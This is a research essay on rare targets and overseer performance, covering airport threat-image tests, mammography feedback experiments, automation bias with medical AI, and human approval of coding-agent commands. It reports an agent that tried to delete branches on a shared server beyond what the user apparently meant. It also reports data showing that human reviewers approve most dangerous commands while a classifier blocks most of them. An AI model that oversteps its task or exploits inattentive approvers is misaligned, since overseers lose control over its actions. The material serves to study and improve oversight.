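Test cases also give overseers practice, which should matter most to those who rarely see real cases. The TSA wants TIP to keep screeners' skills sharp on items they do not routinely see. *Aviation Security Performance Improvement Using Threat Image Projection (TIP)*, a description by the supplier QinetiQ, lists familiarity with threats among the benefits. A benefit from practice is plausible, but the letter experiments could not test it because participants already knew what a T looked like.

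Feedback might also work by making people try harder. Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota (2025), in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, tested this with untrained volunteers, who looked for cancers that the researchers had added to 20 of 500 normal mammograms. In the first of five experiments, a group of 20 volunteers was repeatedly told that most people missed 20% of cancers but that they were missing about 40%, a figure the researchers had invented. This group missed fewer cancers than a group given no feedback (by 1.6 standard deviations) but raised more false alarms (by 1.3). Their ability to tell mammograms with cancers from those without (d′) did not change significantly, so the false feedback had only made them more willing to report a cancer. Invented praise had no effect.

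The researchers then told people that they were making too many errors of both kinds. False alarms rose by 1.0 standard deviation, and misses did not fall significantly.

Honest appeals did better. Signing a promise to search carefully reduced misses in a letter search by 0.8 standard deviations but had no effect in the mammogram task. In the last experiment, volunteers who read about the harm wrong diagnoses cause missed fewer cancers than those who read a neutral passage (a difference of 0.9 standard deviations), with no significant rise in false alarms. Each of these groups had only 20 people, and professional radiologists presumably already know why their work matters.

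### Known answers on a medical labelling platform

In earlier experiments, people became less willing to report a target when feedback showed them how rare targets were, so feedback in which targets are common should make people more willing to report one. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* reports a test of this on DiagnosUs, an app on which people compete for prize money by labelling medical images. The researchers divided 290 users into four groups and asked them whether images of white blood cells showed blasts, the abnormal kind.

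In all four groups, users got no feedback on two-thirds of the images, and 20% of these showed blasts. The other third had known answers, which users saw after responding. Blasts appeared in 20% of these images for two groups and in 50% for the other two. In each pair, one group answered yes or no and the other gave a probability.

When blasts made up 20% of the feedback images, individual users missed 35% to 40% of the blasts in the other images and raised false alarms on 10% to 15% of the normal cells. When blasts made up half of the feedback images, users missed fewer blasts and raised more false alarms, so the two error rates were closer. This change also raised the share of blasts in all the images users saw from 20% to 30%, so the feedback may not account for the whole difference.

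The researchers also used the known answers to correct users' probability judgements afterwards. If somebody's answers are consistently too low on images with known answers, they are probably too low on the rest as well. The correction replaces each probability p with a new one, f(p):

ln[f(p) ÷ (1 − f(p))] = α × ln[p ÷ (1 − p)] + β

The term p ÷ (1 − p) is the odds. A positive β raises every answer, and α makes the answers more or less extreme. The researchers chose the values of α and β that best fitted the images with known answers, then applied those values to the other images.

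In the groups whose feedback was 20% blasts, correcting each person separately raised individual misses to about 60% and lowered false alarms to about 3%. The researchers suggest that the method can overcorrect when each person has seen few known images. Alternatively, the correction may have worked properly, and misses may have been high because one user could tell little from one image. A typical user's error rates imply a d′ of about 1.5. According to the best-criterion formula, an observer with that d′ makes the fewest mistakes at 20% prevalence by missing 58% of blasts and raising false alarms on 5% of other cells.

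Nine people together can tell much more than one person can, so their pooled answer deserves more confidence. But the average of nine cautious probabilities is still cautious. When a group's average for an image was between 29% and 43%, the image was a blast about three-quarters of the time. The researchers therefore applied the correction a second time, to the group averages. With α at 1 and β at 1.7, for example, an average of 36% becomes 75%, while an average of 10% becomes 38%, which still counts as a no.

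After this second correction, groups of nine missed about 9% of blasts and wrongly flagged about 3% of other cells. Groups of nine who had answered yes or no missed 28% of blasts. AI models trained on the corrected labels also missed the fewest blasts. The correction works without anyone becoming more vigilant, but it requires several people to judge every image, so a hospital with one reviewer on duty could not use it.

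### Scoring the screener

Some evidence supports using TIP to compare screeners. Riz à Porta and colleagues cite research in which screeners who found more fictional weapons also did better on a certification test. At the European airport they studied, screeners found 88% of the fictional weapons. The researchers think this figure overstates the share of real threats the same screeners would find, because the fictional ones are sometimes easier to spot.

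A screener can also raise her hit rate just by stopping more bags, so an airport should count her unnecessary stops as well.

Small samples are another problem. Suppose a screener would find 88% of fictional weapons in the long run but sees only 30 a month. If the pass mark is 80%, she will fail about one month in 17 through bad luck. *Using Threat Image Projection Data for Assessing Individual Screener Performance* recommends combining data over a longer period and using a large library of representative threats.

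More frequent tests would make the score more reliable, but they would also change the behaviour the airport wants to measure, because the score would then reflect how well screeners search when weapons seem common. The paper on the labelling experiment recommends keeping two sets of known items: one for measurement, in which targets are as common as in the real work, and one for feedback, with as many targets as seems useful.

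### Recognisable fakes

Screeners can sometimes tell that a threat is fictional. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 TIP images from their own airport. After correction for how the images were chosen, the screeners judged 34% to be unrealistic. Some weapons seemed to pass through another object, such as the heel of a shoe. Others lay where no terrorist would put them, such as a gun on top of a small purse. Screeners judged 65% of the images of loose items in a tray to be unrealistic, compared with 8% of the images of bags. If screeners learn to look for signs of a fake, they may get better at TIP without getting better at finding real weapons.

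Riz à Porta and colleagues reply that most of the images looked realistic and that airports could put more of the weapons inside bags. They would leave some in trays so that screeners keep checking them. Where screeners cannot see the real luggage, an airport can also use complete images of bags containing threats, which staff can inspect for flaws beforehand. The mammography experiment inserted real cases in this way, and the radiologists reported noticing none of the insertions.

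### More false alarms

If test cases work by making targets seem more common, an overseer should lower her criterion, and false alarms should rise. Suppose she has a d′ of 2, treats both kinds of error as equally bad, and checks 10,000 real items, 100 of them with targets. Adding 1,000 test cases raises the apparent prevalence from 1% to 10%. If she adjusts her criterion perfectly to the new prevalence, she finds about 36 more of the real targets and raises about 170 more false alarms. Each extra target found requires about 28 test cases and comes with about five more false alarms.

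Whether that is worthwhile depends on the stakes. At an airport, a false alarm usually means that somebody searches a bag, which is a small inconvenience compared with the benefit of finding a bomb. In breast screening, it means recalling a healthy woman. Kunar and colleagues point out that the anxiety can last for up to a year and that some women put off or refuse later screening. The letter experiments suggest that the harm may sometimes be smaller than this comparison implies, because participants found more targets mainly by looking in better places.

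### Failures that the tests leave out

An organisation can only insert errors that it has thought of. This seems to me the most serious weakness of test cases, because people in the letter experiments showed no improvement on the target that the tests left out. Real threats vary a great deal, and Becker and colleagues doubt that an airport could test often enough to cover them all. An AI tool may also start making new kinds of error after an update, and the existing test cases would not include them.

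Test images may only need to resemble the real threats. In an earlier experiment by Wolfe and colleagues, a block of practice on guns and knives helped people find other guns and knives. Becker and colleagues think that varied tests might prepare people for a whole category such as weapons, although nobody has yet shown this. An organisation can also keep its library of test images up to date. The TSA replaces images that nearly everyone finds and reviews those that many people miss, but it has done so with incomplete records. In 2013, nearly 14% of American airports sent it no TIP results. GAO reports that, after the audit, the agency issued new procedures for collecting them.

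### Deceiving staff

Test cases deceive people, at least briefly, and a screener who fails one can be taken off duty. A test case can also cause harm if someone acts on it. A made-up cancer case must not lead to a real appointment, and researchers who plant a dangerous command among an AI agent's requests, as in a coding study described later, must make sure it cannot run.

The usual defence of these tests is that staff know about the programme, though not which items are tests. A screener who finds a fictional gun learns the truth within seconds. Such tests are much easier to justify than telling people that they are missing 40% of cancers when the number is made up. An employer would probably also struggle to keep up such a lie, since staff who discovered it would have reason to distrust accurate feedback too. In Kunar and colleagues' experiment, the people who heard false criticism reported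 the least effort and motivation, even though they missed the fewest cancers. An employer who wants fewer misses could first try explaining truthfully what a miss does to a patient.

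## Medical images with AI: wrong advice and reader experience

In *Automation bias in action*, Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) had ten mammogram readers use an AI tool on cases it often got wrong. The readers worked for the British breast screening programme and had a median of 14 years' experience. They first read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read the same 60 with a commercial tool that marked suspicious areas and scored each from 0 to 100. Cameras tracked their eyes. The tool had missed 14 of the 40 cancers and marked something on 14 of the 20 normal mammograms.

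The median reader found 71% of the 14 cancers that the tool missed when reading without it (about ten), and 39% when reading with it (five or six). On the 14 normal mammograms that the tool had wrongly marked, false alarms fell from 79% without the tool to 61% with it, although one would expect the marks to cause more. AuntMinnie's news report on the study, *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography*, shows one of these normal cases. Six of the ten readers reported something suspicious on it without AI, but only two did with the tool's three marks on the screen. The highest score on those marks was 35, so readers may have taken a low score as reassurance.

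Readers therefore became less willing to recall a woman, both when the tool had missed a cancer and when it had marked a healthy breast. A rough calculation that treats the 28 cases the tool got wrong as one test shows that the criterion (how much evidence readers demanded before recalling a woman) changed more than d′ (how well they told cancers from normal cases). The criterion rose from −0.68 to 0, while d′ fell by about 0.3. Both values of d′ are below zero because the cancers in this group looked more innocent than the normal cases did.

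Readers' eye movements also changed slightly. On cancers that the tool had missed, readers made 0.44 fixations a second, down from 0.47. On normal cases that it had wrongly marked, each fixation lasted 0.54 seconds, down from 0.56. According to Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*, Taib and colleagues interpret these changes as reduced search effort. But a 6% drop in fixation rate seems too small to explain why readers missed almost half of the cancers they had found before. In the experiments with virtual cubes, people often had the target in view and still answered no, and something similar may have happened here.

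The AI round always came second, and no comparison group read the cases twice without AI, so part of the change could come from rereading. The readers also had no experience with AI tools, although they had read mammograms for years. Paola Clauser, a radiologist whose editorial Hall quotes, worries that readers may become so used to a good tool that they overlook a change in its performance after a software update. She recommends that each hospital regularly test its tool on a separate set of local cases.

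### Prompts in a search for rare cancers

Kunar and colleagues report that computer prompts offset the low-prevalence effect when they correctly point to the targets, but that people miss more cancers when the prompts are wrong. Patterson and Kunar (2024), in *The message matters*, add that people given wrong prompts miss more than those who search without computer help. Telling people to ignore the prompts did not stop the prompts from drawing their attention, but telling them that the system was fallible reduced the problem.

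Patterson and Kunar wanted to know whether a written message would cause less trouble than a mark on the image. They asked 152 students to look for cancers that the researchers had added to 10% of 300 mammograms. The computer flagged two-thirds of the cancers and a third of the normal images. Each student saw one of four designs:

| Message on flagged images | Message on all other images |
|---|---|
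| "Cancer Present" | None |
| "Cancer Likely" | None |
| "Cancer Present" | "Cancer Absent" |
| "Cancer Likely" | "Cancer Not Likely" |

Students missed the fewest cancers with the first design. They missed more when every image carried a message, presumably because an explicit all-clear, unlike the absence of a message, gives people a reason to stop looking. False alarms did not differ between the four designs.

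The definite wording, "Cancer Present", widened the gap between flagged cancers, which students found more often, and unflagged ones, which they missed more often. It still gave better results overall because there were twice as many flagged cancers as unflagged ones. If the computer had flagged only a third of the cancers, the same wording might have made results worse. The comparison is also uncertain because different students tested each design, nobody searched without messages, and in the second design students missed flagged cancers more often than unflagged ones, which Patterson and Kunar could not explain.

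Some of what they call over-reliance, the gap in detection between flagged and unflagged cancers, is reasonable. Of the 110 flagged images, 20 contained a cancer (18%), compared with 10 of the 190 unflagged images (5%). A careful reader who knew this would require more evidence before reporting a cancer on an unflagged image, and so would miss more of the cancers there.

Another way to limit the damage is to make people search before they see the prompt. Patterson and Kunar cite laboratory work in which this order led to the best detection. Searching first helped when a prompt marked the wrong place but made no clear difference when a cancer had no prompt, so it may do little to prevent the kind of error that misled the British readers.

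A small experiment with radiologists is also discouraging. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* describes how Filippo Pesapane's team in Milan asked six breast radiologists to assess 200 mammograms. The team secretly shifted 30% of the AI's ratings by one step on BI-RADS, the standard scale for rating how suspicious a breast image looks. Radiologists who saw a wrong rating before forming an opinion followed it in 36% of cases. Those who formed an opinion first changed a correct answer to match the wrong rating in 34% of cases.

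Both figures fell to about 17% when the radiologists also saw a heatmap of the areas that had influenced the AI. By then they were reading the same mammograms for the third time, which may have helped. The heatmaps also presumably came from the unaltered AI, so they could have contradicted the false ratings. If a real tool missed a cancer, its heatmap would not mark the cancer either.

### Study sets full of cancer

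Two-thirds of the British test cases and half of the Milan ones were cancers. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) tests how much such a high share matters by comparing readings of the same images in a screening clinic and in a study. It used 758 mammograms from the Karolinska hospital in Stockholm, half of them from women diagnosed with cancer within two years, along with the hospital radiologists' original decision on each one. Three other radiologists then read them all, in pairs, first without AI and at least six weeks later with it. Nobody told them how many cancers to expect.

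| Reading | Cancers found | False alarms | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original screening, no AI | 61% | 2% | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| Study, no AI | 81% | 33% | 1.3 | −0.2 |
| Study, with AI | 75% | 14% | 1.8 | 0.2 |
| AI alone | 69% | 4% | 2.2 | 0.6 |

The d′ and c values follow from the published counts. Without AI, the study's radiologists found many more of the cancers than the original readers had, but raised about 20 times as many false alarms. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues think the radiologists gradually noticed how common cancer was and unconsciously lowered their cut-off. Their d′ was also lower, probably because the original readers could see earlier images and notes on symptoms. The comparison also favored the original readers because a woman they recalled was more likely to have her cancer diagnosed within the two years.

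Adding the AI moved the radiologists back towards the strictness of ordinary screening. The manufacturer's tool used a cut-off that earlier research had matched to the false-alarm rate of an average radiologist in a clinic. After seeing its output, individual readers withdrew 168 suspicions and raised only six new ones. As a result, they missed 39 cancers that they had found without AI and found 16 others, while false alarms fell from 124 to 53.

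The AI lowered detection in the study because the readers there had a lower threshold for recall than the AI. In the original screening, readers had a higher threshold than the AI, so following it might have led them to recall more women and find more cancers. The same advice could raise or lower detection depending on the readers' own threshold, so the study doesn't show that this tool makes clinics miss cancers.

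Results from a large American screening programme fit this account. *Mammography Study Suggests AI Can Bolster the Ability of General Radiologists* (Hall, 2026) reports that general radiologists found 3.76 cancers per 1,000 examinations before they had an AI tool and 4.99 with it, while the share of women they recalled rose from 9.1% to 10.4%. The tool alone may not explain these changes, because a breast specialist also looked again when it flagged a suspected cancer that the radiologist had passed. The study had no data on cancers that everyone missed, and its lead author works for the company that makes the tool.

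Test sets also contain far more AI errors than radiologists meet in a clinic. If a tool misses 31% of cancers, as the AI did on its own at Karolinska, a radiologist who sees 15 to 20 cancers a year in screening meets about five such misses a year. The British readers met 14 in a set of 60. People who see a tool fail that often have good reason to distrust it, so laboratory studies may understate how far radiologists rely on AI in daily work. But a set full of cancers also makes readers more willing to call an image suspicious. In a clinic, they might have found fewer than 71% of those 14 cancers even without AI, so wrong advice would have had less room to lower their detection rate. Nobody knows which distortion is larger, so the fall of 32 points could overstate or understate the effect in a real clinic.

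### Wrong advice and inexperienced readers

Less experienced readers generally follow wrong advice more often. *Augmentation or erosion* summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with what they believed was a new AI product. Its first ten suggestions were all correct, to earn the radiologists' trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Experience | Correct ratings, AI right | Correct ratings, AI wrong |
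|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Great | 82% | 46% |

The three groups of readers were almost equally accurate when the AI's advice was good. When it was bad, the most experienced readers were right more than twice as often as the least experienced, but they were still wrong more often than right. These figures compare good advice with bad advice, so they don't show how much bad advice reduced accuracy compared with no advice.

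*Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025) did make that comparison. Nine radiologists in Munich looked for aneurysms (bulges in the arteries of the brain) on 20 scans. Three were trainees with at most a year of brain imaging, three were qualified radiologists and three were brain-imaging specialists. Each read every scan once with AI and once without. The AI had marked a harmless vessel as an aneurysm on ten of the scans.

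Without AI, the trainees rated 63.3% of these harmless vessels as certainly free of an aneurysm, but only 23.3% when the AI falsely marked them. The middle group's share fell from 60% to 47%, and the specialists' stayed at 63.3%. A less confident rating is not yet a wrong diagnosis, but it led to more follow-up scans. The trainees recommended a follow-up MRI for 21 of the 30 vessels they judged, compared with 9 without AI.

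The specialists' steadiness is reassuring only about false marks, because the researchers did not set out to test aneurysms the AI had missed, and many readers said they trusted the software to have found everything important. Over the whole set, the trainees found 69% of the aneurysms without the AI and all of them with it. Their false alarms also rose from 19% to 34%, though with so few scans the rise could be chance.

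Some deference to AI has little to do with skill. Two of the radiologists told Kim and colleagues that they would feel bound to follow up an AI finding for legal reasons even when they doubted it. A radiologist in that position recommends the scan even though she can tell the mark is wrong, so more practice with aneurysms would not change her decision.

Other experiments also found that wrong advice affected less experienced readers more. The least experienced pair in Milan followed 42% of the wrong ratings and the most experienced pair 30%, though two readers per group are too few to generalize from. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, trainee radiologists chose the right next step in 84% of cases when a chatbot's estimate of the cancer risk was correct and in 67% when it was wrong. Accuracy fell among trainees early in their residency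 but stayed about the same among advanced trainees.

Patterson and Kunar discuss a proposal to have experienced staff verify the cases that an AI flags and leave the unflagged ones to junior staff. They advise against it for cancer screening because junior readers seem to depend more on the AI, and the cancers it misses are among the unflagged cases.

People sometimes defer less to a machine than to a colleague. In many European screening programmes, a second reader checks the first. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared final decisions when the first opinion came from an AI and when it came from a person. When that opinion was wrong, the odds of a correct final decision were about twice as high if it came from an AI. Overall accuracy was still lower with the AI, 80.8% against 85.0%, because its first opinions included more false alarms.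 A second human reader may be a weaker check on another human than hospitals assume.

### Large gains and copied errors

The people most misled by wrong AI advice are often those who benefit most from AI. *AI-Assisted Fracture Detection in Orthopedic and Trauma Imaging* (Glinkowski, Kamiński and Obuchowicz, 2026) reviewed research on AI tools for finding broken bones in X-rays. Emergency physicians and junior radiology trainees found many more fractures with AI, while general radiologists improved a little and specialists in bone imaging hardly at all. The review does not pool the figures, and many of the studies used image sets with a higher proportion of fractures than an emergency department would see, but the pattern recurs across studies.

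In a test of fetal ultrasound, physicians performed much better with AI but also copied its answers heavily. *AI assistance for fetal ultrasound interpretation in a multi-reader study* (Morisset, Logé-Munerel and colleagues, 2026) describes the test, in which 13 American physicians looked for eight signs of abnormality, such as wrongly placed heart vessels, in 750 still images. A third of the images showed one. With AI, the physicians found 88.5% of the abnormalities instead of 54.2%, their false alarms fell from 19% to 12%, and they took 23 seconds per image instead of 40. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes the software.

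When the AI overlooked an abnormality, the physicians agreed with it 70% of the time. When it reported one that wasn't there, they agreed 76% of the time. These figures are approximate because the paper's percentages do not all add up. They also overstate the harm the AI did, because the physicians would have made some of these errors anyway. Without AI, they missed 46% of abnormalities. If the images the AI got wrong were of average difficulty, its misses added about 24 points to the physicians' miss rate, and its false alarms added about 57 points to their false alarm rate. Those images were probably harder than average, in which case the AI did less harm than this.

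Reading a still image is also easier to study than scanning a patient. According to *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, no experiment has yet given sonographers deliberately wrong AI advice during a live scan. Sonographers choose which images to capture, so one who is reassured by the AI might stop before reaching the view that shows the defect.

In pathology the balance was closer. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 people who work with tissue samples, nearly all of them pathologists, to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in each of 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate. About half of the AI's estimates were highly accurate, and the rest contained substantial errors. For one genetic test it matters whether the share of tumour cells is above or below 25%, so the researchers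 counted how often each person's estimate was on the correct side of that threshold.

Of the 560 answers given with AI, 38 changed from right to wrong when the person followed bad advice, and 29 changed from wrong to right. On this measure, following the AI lost more correct answers than it gained, although the average estimate moved closer to the truth. The researchers report the 38 answers as a 7% rate of automation bias, but they divide by all 560 answers, including those for which the AI was correct and could not have misled anyone. The rate among cases with bad advice must be higher.

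When people abandoned correct answers, their estimates were off by an average of 28 percentage points under time pressure, compared with 19 without it. Time pressure did not make them abandon correct answers more often. Pathologists with longer careers relied on the AI somewhat less. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI) to 1 (adopting its answer), reliance fell by 0.06 for each step up in experience, for example from 5–10 years to 10–15. Only two participants had worked for less than five years.

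### When wrong advice outweighs right advice

Pesapane, in *What should we teach radiology residents now that the algorithm reads too?*, compares the British experiment with the American screening study, which appeared in the same journal a week later. AI made experienced readers miss cancers in the British experiment and brought generalists up to the level of specialists in the American study. He argues that the human reader explains the difference. The readers may well matter, but the two findings would be compatible even if the readers were identical, because the British result covers only cancers that the AI missed, while the American result is an average over everything the AI got right and wrong.

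A simple formula connects them:

net change = q·g − (1 − q)·h

Here q is the share of cases on which the AI is right, g is how much the reader's accuracy rises on those cases, and h is how much it falls on the others. The AI neither helps nor harms when q·g equals (1 − q)·h. Solving for q gives the break-even point:

q = h ÷ (g + h)

A reader is better off with any AI that is right more often than this, if all errors are equally bad.

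Few experiments measure both g and h, but *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* does. People working or training in radiography interpreted X-rays before and after seeing an AI's opinion. Across all participants, accuracy rose by 13.4 points when the AI was right (g) and fell by 4.8 when it was wrong (h), so the break-even point is 4.8 ÷ 18.2, or 26%. Students gained 13.0 points but lost 9.6, which puts their break-even point at 42%. With an AI that is right 90% of the time, accuracy would rise by about 12 points for all participants and 11 for students.

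A hypothetical example illustrates how experience could produce the mixed results in this field. A novice and an expert answer a yes-or-no question about each scan. Alone, the novice is right 60% of the time and the expert 90%, and each is as accurate on the scans the AI gets wrong as on the rest. The novice accepts the AI's answer 80% of the time when she is wrong and the AI is right, and 60% of the time when she is right and the AI is wrong. For the expert, these rates are 50% and 10%.

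For the novice, g is 40% × 80%, or 32 points, because only the 40% of cases she would have got wrong can improve. Her h is 60% × 60%, or 36 points. For the expert, the same calculations give a g of 5 points and an h of 9 points.

| | Novice | Expert |
|---|---|---|
| Gain when the AI is right (g) | 32 points | 5 points |
| Loss when the AI is wrong (h) | 36 points | 9 points |
| Break-even q | 53% | 64% |
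| Net change if the AI is right 95% of the time | +29 points | +4 points |
| Net change if it is right 60% of the time | +5 points | −1 point |
| Net change if it is right 40% of the time | −9 points | −3 points |
| Share of the AI's errors caught | 24% | 81% |

In the aneurysm study, novices gained far more than experts from a good AI and lost far more each time it was wrong. An AI must be more accurate to help experts than to help novices, so a mediocre one can help novices while hindering experts.

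The last row matters most for oversight. With an AI that is right 95% of the time, the novice's accuracy rises by 29 points, but she lets three-quarters of the AI's errors through. A hospital that measured only its staff's accuracy with and without AI would see only her improvement. If it had bought the AI expecting her to catch its mistakes, it would have much less protection than it thought.

Asking people to trust the AI less does not necessarily help. Suppose a reader cannot tell good advice from bad, so she accepts the same share of the AI's corrections whether they are right or wrong. That share appears in both g and h and cancels out of the break-even formula, so the break-even point is her own accuracy. If the AI is more accurate than she is, she benefits from its advice, and trusting it less reduces that benefit. A better ability to tell the AI's errors from its correct answers,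 which is an overseer's d′, would help in every case.

The invented numbers don't account for the fact that cases that are hard for an AI are often hard for people too. This makes h smaller, because wrong advice cannot make a reader miss a case she would have missed anyway. The formula also treats q and h as independent, but people probably trust an AI more when it is right more often, so h may grow with q. If the novice came to accept 95% of the misleading advice from an AI that was right 99% of the time, she would still gain 31 points overall, but she would catch only 3% of the AI's errors.

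Misses and false alarms also need separate calculations because they do different amounts of harm. For cancers alone, q is the share that the AI finds. If q is 69%, as at Karolinska, and h is 32 points, as in the British experiment, the AI would have to raise readers' detection of the cancers it marks by more than 14 points to make up for the ones it misses. That is impossible for a reader who already finds 90% of the marked cancers. If the AI found 90% of cancers, a gain of about 4 points would be enough. These figures come from different studies, so they illustrate the arithmetic rather than predict results at any clinic.

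The most serious mistake is to rely on a single figure for q, because an AI can be right on 95% of all cases and on only 40% of some uncommon type. The novice in the table would gain 29 points on average but lose 9 on that type, and the loss would hardly show in the average if the type made up one case in a hundred. Glinkowski and colleagues found a similar difference with fractures, where AI did well on hips and limbs but worse on neck injuries, multiple fractures and rare patterns. A doctor who seldom sees neck fractures has the least knowledge of her own to rely on there, and the AI's good record on wrists and ankles gives her little reason to doubt its advice.

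### Years of practice and number of cases

Most of these experiments sorted readers by years of practice or stage of training, neither of which measures how many cases of a given type a reader sees. In the American screening study, the 60 general radiologists had a median of 19 years' experience and the 35 breast specialists had 11. The generalists improved significantly with AI and the specialists did not. If years of experience were a good guide, the generalists should have had less to gain. The likelier explanation is that the specialists read breast images all day, while the generalists read them among many other kinds of scan.

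Kim and colleagues came closer to measuring exposure to the type of case by recording years of experience in brain imaging separately from years in radiology. Morisset and colleagues grouped physicians by experience with high-risk pregnancies, in which fetal defects are more common. They compared the groups' accuracy with and without AI, but not how often each group copied the AI's errors. None of the experiments grouped readers by the number of aneurysms, cancers or heart defects they had handled in the past year, so none shows how exposure affects a reader's response to wrong advice.

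A rural generalist with twenty years in practice may have seen about twenty brain bleeds, fewer than a city specialist sees in six months. A study that sorted readers by years in practice would group her with the very experienced readers, whose ratings of aneurysms did not change when the AI was wrong. Her hospital's records could show how many bleeds she has read. Researchers could collect these counts from many hospitals, give every doctor the same scans and the same wrong advice, and compare doctors who had equally long careers but very different numbers of cases.

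## Coding agents: one dangerous command among many safe ones

A radiologist can overrule an AI tool before anyone treats the patient. Software developers have more to check when they use a coding agent, an AI program that writes code and runs commands on their computers. To fix one bug, an agent might search a project's files, edit three of them, install a package and run some tests. Almost all such steps are harmless, but one bad command can delete a company's database or publish its passwords.

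### What the overseer sees

According to Anthropic's March 2026 post *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the company's coding agent, Claude Code, at the time asked the user for permission by default before running a command or changing a file. The user could allow or refuse the action, and could also tell the agent to stop asking about commands of that kind.

The approval request usually shows the command itself, which may reveal little about what the command will do. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), an analysis of 290 incident reports, gives the example of `python3 setup.py`, which looks like a routine installation step but runs whatever code the file contains. Uninformative prompts contributed to 31 of the incidents. In 80, users had let the agent act without asking, to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session.

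According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), users learn the most from requests that show a plan or a preview of file changes, and the least from requests to run a single command, which are the most common kind in real products.

Many people stop reading the prompts. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 users said they chose "Always Allow" just to get rid of them, and only three read them carefully. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) argues that designers should not treat repeated approval as a sign of trust, because people may just be tired or under pressure to deliver.

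### One dangerous prompt per tester

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment on how well people do this job. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor, and each worked through a coding session in an environment built for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission prompt as a test, like an airport's fictional gun. Only the text changed, so approving it did no damage.

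Just 143 testers (13.6%) refused the command. Anthropic gave the same commands to a classifier, a separate AI model that decides whether to block each action, and it blocked 937 of them (89%). The published counts give the full comparison:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

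The testers refused 15% of the commands that the classifier blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed, so the commands that the classifier missed seem to have been hard for people too. If a tester had checked every command the classifier allowed, the two together would have stopped 89.6% of the commands, only slightly more than the 89.0% for the classifier alone.

Testers also did worse as sessions went on, refusing about 17% of the dangerous commands that came early and about 5% of those that came after 50 or more other prompts. The classifier's refusal rate stayed the same.

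Anthropic published these results to justify a change to its product. The setting may also have made people look more careless than they are, because the testers had none of their own work to lose. Someone who thinks an environment is disposable may reasonably approve a command they would refuse at work. But dangerous commands in real work are often less obvious than the ones in the study, so people might miss even more of them.

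The experiment also can't show that testers missed the dangerous command because such commands were rare. Each tester saw exactly one, so there was no comparison group that saw them often. By the fiftieth prompt, a tester may have grown tired and may also have learned that the prompts are nearly always safe. Either could explain the fall from 17% to 5%. The fall could also reflect a difference between people, if hasty testers got through more prompts. Anthropic does not report how often testers refused safe commands, which would help to show whether they had stopped reading or had become more reluctant to refuse.

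Tiredness from the session is unlikely to be the main cause, because 83% of testers approved the dangerous command even when it came early. They may have been used to approving commands in their ordinary work, or they may not have understood what this one would do. To separate these causes, researchers could show some testers one dangerous command in every five prompts and others one in every hundred, and give half of each group a plain description of what each command does.

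*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested oversight when bad requests were common. People with no software background supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying travel insurance. The 34 people who had to approve every action blocked 60% of those seven actions. That is more than four times the testers' rate, but the requests were in plain language and the session was short, so rarity alone may not explain the gap.

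Another group in Yan's experiment gives some reason to doubt that rarity was decisive. An AI model let eight legitimate actions through and asked these 44 people about the other ten, so 70% of their prompts were for bad actions, compared with 39% for people who saw every action. They blocked 54% of the bad actions, which is no improvement. They may have assumed the model had already dealt with anything serious, or the frequency of bad requests may matter less once they are this common.

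### Commands and plans

Users of Claude Code approve nearly every command in ordinary work too. Anthropic put the approval rate for permission prompts at 93% in March 2026 and 97% in August. However, users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents for whole tasks.

If one command in a thousand is dangerous, a perfect overseer would approve 99.9% of commands, so a 97% approval rate does not prove carelessness. People presumably also reject some reasonable plans because they wanted something else, so not every rejection is a caught error.

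Still, the difference suggests that people engage more with plans. This makes sense, because a plan is largely about the goal, which the user knows better than anyone, while a permission prompt is about one step in a method she probably didn't choose. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), an analysis of about 400,000 sessions, found that users made about 70% of the decisions about what to do but only 20% of the decisions about how to do it. Asking people to approve plans would also give them fewer, larger decisions.

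But a harmless plan can lead to a harmful command. In one incident Anthropic describes, a user asked the agent to clean up old branches, which are separate versions of a project's code. The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the user may have meant only the copies on her own machine. If she had approved a plan to "clean up old branches", she would not have known which branches the agent would delete. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as an accurate description of what it would do.

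Careful review of the finished code does not fill this gap, because a command that sends a password to an outside server may leave no trace in the code. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61% often approved at least one type of action without a close look, compared with 67% of the rest, a difference that could be due to chance. However, developers who inspected diffs, which show what has changed in a file, were less likely to approve four risky types of action without a close look, including destructive commands.

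Of the developers who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved some type of action without looking closely, compared with 43% of those who had not. Heavy users may both hear of more problems and approve more actions this way, but the association remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents.

### Faulty code that passes its tests

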